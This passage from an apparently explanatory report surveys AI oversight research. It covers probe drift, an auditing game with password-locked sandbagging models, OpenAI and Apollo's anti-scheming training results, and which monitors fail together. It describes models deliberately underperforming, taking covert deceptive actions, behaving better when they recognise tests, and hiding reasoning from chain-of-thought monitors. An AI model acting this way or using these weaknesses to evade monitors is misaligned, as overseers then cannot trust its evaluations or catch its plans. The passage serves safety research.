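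Training can also change what internal states mean, which researchers call representational drift. A probe has fixed weights, so if further training moves the pattern for "deception", the probe can stop working without warning. Taylor wants researchers to measure whether concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether this makes it harder to build such tools afterwards. The bottom row of the table shows the difficulty. After safety training, both the signal and the misbehaviour weakened, as a developer would hope. But the signal would also have weakened if it had only become harder to read. The researchers could separate these explanations only because they knew about the flaw and could test for it.

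### Audits with planted flaws

Researchers can find out how well an audit works before anyone relies on it by testing it on models with known, planted flaws. Auditors don't know which models are flawed, and a referee who does know scores their answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise on sandbagging, run by UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

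A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The referee could use the password to check what those two were able to do. The other three were benign, though the red team could give any of the five harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the models trained to underperform without doing any training itself, and another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models.

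The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model benign.

Over the exercise and the analysis that followed, the researchers tried ten methods.

| What the method uses | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
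| Outputs only | Reading transcripts; special prompts; a technique based on user personas | Very little success |
| Internal states | Deception probes; sandbagging probes; sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features; fuzzing, which adds noise inside the model | Promising but fragile |
| Further training | Training on the test in question; training on other tests; training the model not to refuse | The first restored full performance; the other two were unreliable |

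Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many of its tests, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered them. The blue team had trouble validating the probes and didn't know how much to trust them when they contradicted other evidence. The researchers tried sandbagging probes, sparse autoencoders and fuzzing only after the game, when they already knew the answers, so success with those methods is weaker evidence.

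When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, it recovered its full performance every time. But some benign models also improved, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The team's post, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, adds that the sandbaggers probably weren't different enough from benign models that hadn't yet shown their full ability.

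Removing sandbagging may be enough for a safety framework in some cases, because a developer checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold needs its best score and doesn't need to know why the first score was lower. Removing it could repair the evidence that a model is incapable of severe harm, which OpenAI's doubts about detecting covert sandbagging had weakened. It wouldn't show whether the model was planning anything, and AISI points out that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. Training on a correct answer is also difficult for open-ended work such as research, because perfect demonstrations are hard to write.

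The planted sandbaggers may have been harder to find than natural ones because the red team trained the behaviour in directly. The models didn't need to reason about underperforming, so a CoT monitor would have had no such reasoning to detect. Taylor and colleagues think this setup is too pessimistic for today's models but appropriate for future models that don't need a CoT to decide when to underperform. But a password-locked model may recover its abilities more easily than one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

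Audits generally seem to work better on flaws that a model can describe. Taylor writes that auditors can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, for example by reading the model's internal states. Flaws that the model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find.

An audit could take over part of the monitor's role if auditors who didn't know the answers found nearly all the planted flaws in a large and varied set of models, and rarely accused a benign model. The sandbagging game had only two sandbaggers, both built on the same base model, so its researchers don't claim a detection rate. Even a very good audit would describe the model only on the day of the test, so it wouldn't replace a monitor that can interrupt an agent halfway through a job.

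### Training models not to scheme

A developer could depend less on detection if its models rarely tried to deceive anyone. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to achieve this in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The first principle prohibits covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations and to stop and ask for help if it can't comply.

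They then measured covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, in more than 180 environments that differed from those in training.

| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chat conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two reductions are about thirtyfold, but deception in realistic chats fell only by about half. OpenAI says the chat figures come from a different method and aren't directly comparable, and that it doesn't fully understand the gap.

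Test awareness may be part of the explanation. The trained models recognised evaluations more often, and when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the CoT, covert behaviour increased. When they inserted such thoughts, it decreased. But for awareness to explain the whole drop from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests. This assumes that recognising a test stopped o3 from scheming completely, and that its tendency to scheme when it didn't suspect a test stayed the same. Such a high recognition rate is harder to rule out because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in the CoT, as the blackmail test showed.

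According to a third-party summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the paper behind these results, hidden goals can persist through the training, and later training for capabilities erodes the benefit. The order of training stages would therefore matter, and a developer would have to repeat the tests after each stage.

Anti-scheming training, which might replace CoT monitoring, also depends on it. OpenAI warns that its results rely on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, because a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better. The researchers used the CoT to try to tell them apart.

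Gurnee and colleagues tried a related method. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on a reflection based on ethical principles. Its behaviour also improved on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those patterns, so the patterns seem to have influenced the behaviour. But the experiment also shows that training can change what the lens displays, which is a reason to keep the lens out of the training signal.

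Anti-scheming training could justify less monitoring only if covert actions stayed rare when researchers internally suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and if this still held after further capability training. Even then, it would provide evidence only about how often the model misbehaves, and a safeguard also has to handle the remaining cases.

### Which substitutes would fail together with the CoT?

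*Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and some of them would affect several methods at once.

If models get better at recognizing tests, the most direct threat is to audits. Better recognition would also weaken the evidence for anti-scheming training and any estimate of a monitor's detection rate that comes from staged cases. Training to remove sandbagging is less vulnerable, since it may restore a model's performance whether or not the model knows it is being tested.

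A move to latent reasoning would remove much of the text that CoT monitors read, which is also the main source of labels for new probes. Tools that read activations might still work, because the reasoning must still happen somewhere in the model, but that depends on whether the model's concepts resemble human ones. The experts disagreed about that, and about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. If models also stored their memories as numbers instead of text, monitors could no longer read the notes that carry a long plan from one session to the next.

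More reinforcement learning could give a model more control over its CoT and also shift the internal patterns that probes look for. The same training run could therefore make a developer's CoT monitor unusable and degrade the probes meant to back it up. UK AISI warns that such pressures could compound and that developers could miss some of the loss, because they don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

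Action-only monitoring doesn't depend on a readable chain of thought. *Loss of Oversight* treats it as a minimum safeguard that works when the harmful action is obviously incriminating but isn't sufficient alone. Action-only monitoring also gets harder as models do work that people can't easily understand. Containment, which limits what an agent can access, depends least on knowing what the agent is thinking, but it provides no evidence about the agent's plans.

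One of the questions Taylor most wants researched is which monitoring methods fail together. Researchers could study this by running a CoT monitor, a probe and an action-only monitor on the same planted cases and checking whether they miss the same ones more often than chance would predict.

### Matching the research to the broken condition

The first six rows of the table follow the five conditions for CoT monitoring, plus coverage. The last two concern the evidence that a model is unable or unlikely to cause severe harm.

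| What has failed | Candidate research | Readiness in late 2026 | Decisive experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model no longer needs a CoT for complex reasoning | Shortened forward passes; the Jacobian lens | A proposal; a research tool that Anthropic has used in an audit | Plant a plan that a model can carry out silently, and see whether the lens reveals it before the model acts, at a false alarm rate low enough for daily use |
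| People can't read the CoT | Text-based reasoning and memory; a penalty on private codes | Available as design choices; tested in controlled experiments | After long reinforcement learning, have people predict a model's next action from its CoT, and compare their accuracy with an earlier version |
| The CoT leaves out what mattered | Mutual-information training; mitigations for output supervision | Works on deliberately damaged models | Restore detection of unplanted misbehaviour in a frontier model, then continue ordinary training and test again |
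| The monitor misses what is there | Probes as a second reader | In some production use, but poorly validated for deception | Test the probe on verified deception that it hasn't learned from and that the CoT monitor missed |
| The CoT adds nothing to action-only monitoring | Better action-only monitoring; probes | Action-only monitoring is usable now as a floor | Run all the monitors on the same cases and count those that every one of them misses |
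| Nobody monitored the activity | Automatic monitoring and complete logs | Mostly an engineering task | Stage incidents in every type of workload and time how long staff take to stop them |
| Low test scores may reflect sandbagging | Training on correct answers | Works on planted sandbaggers when answers are checkable | Recover the full ability of models that underperform for reasons of their own, on open-ended tasks |
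| The model may be inclined to deceive | Anti-scheming training | Large reductions in tests, smaller in realistic chats | Suppress test awareness inside the model, repeat the tests after further capability training, and see whether covert actions stay rare |
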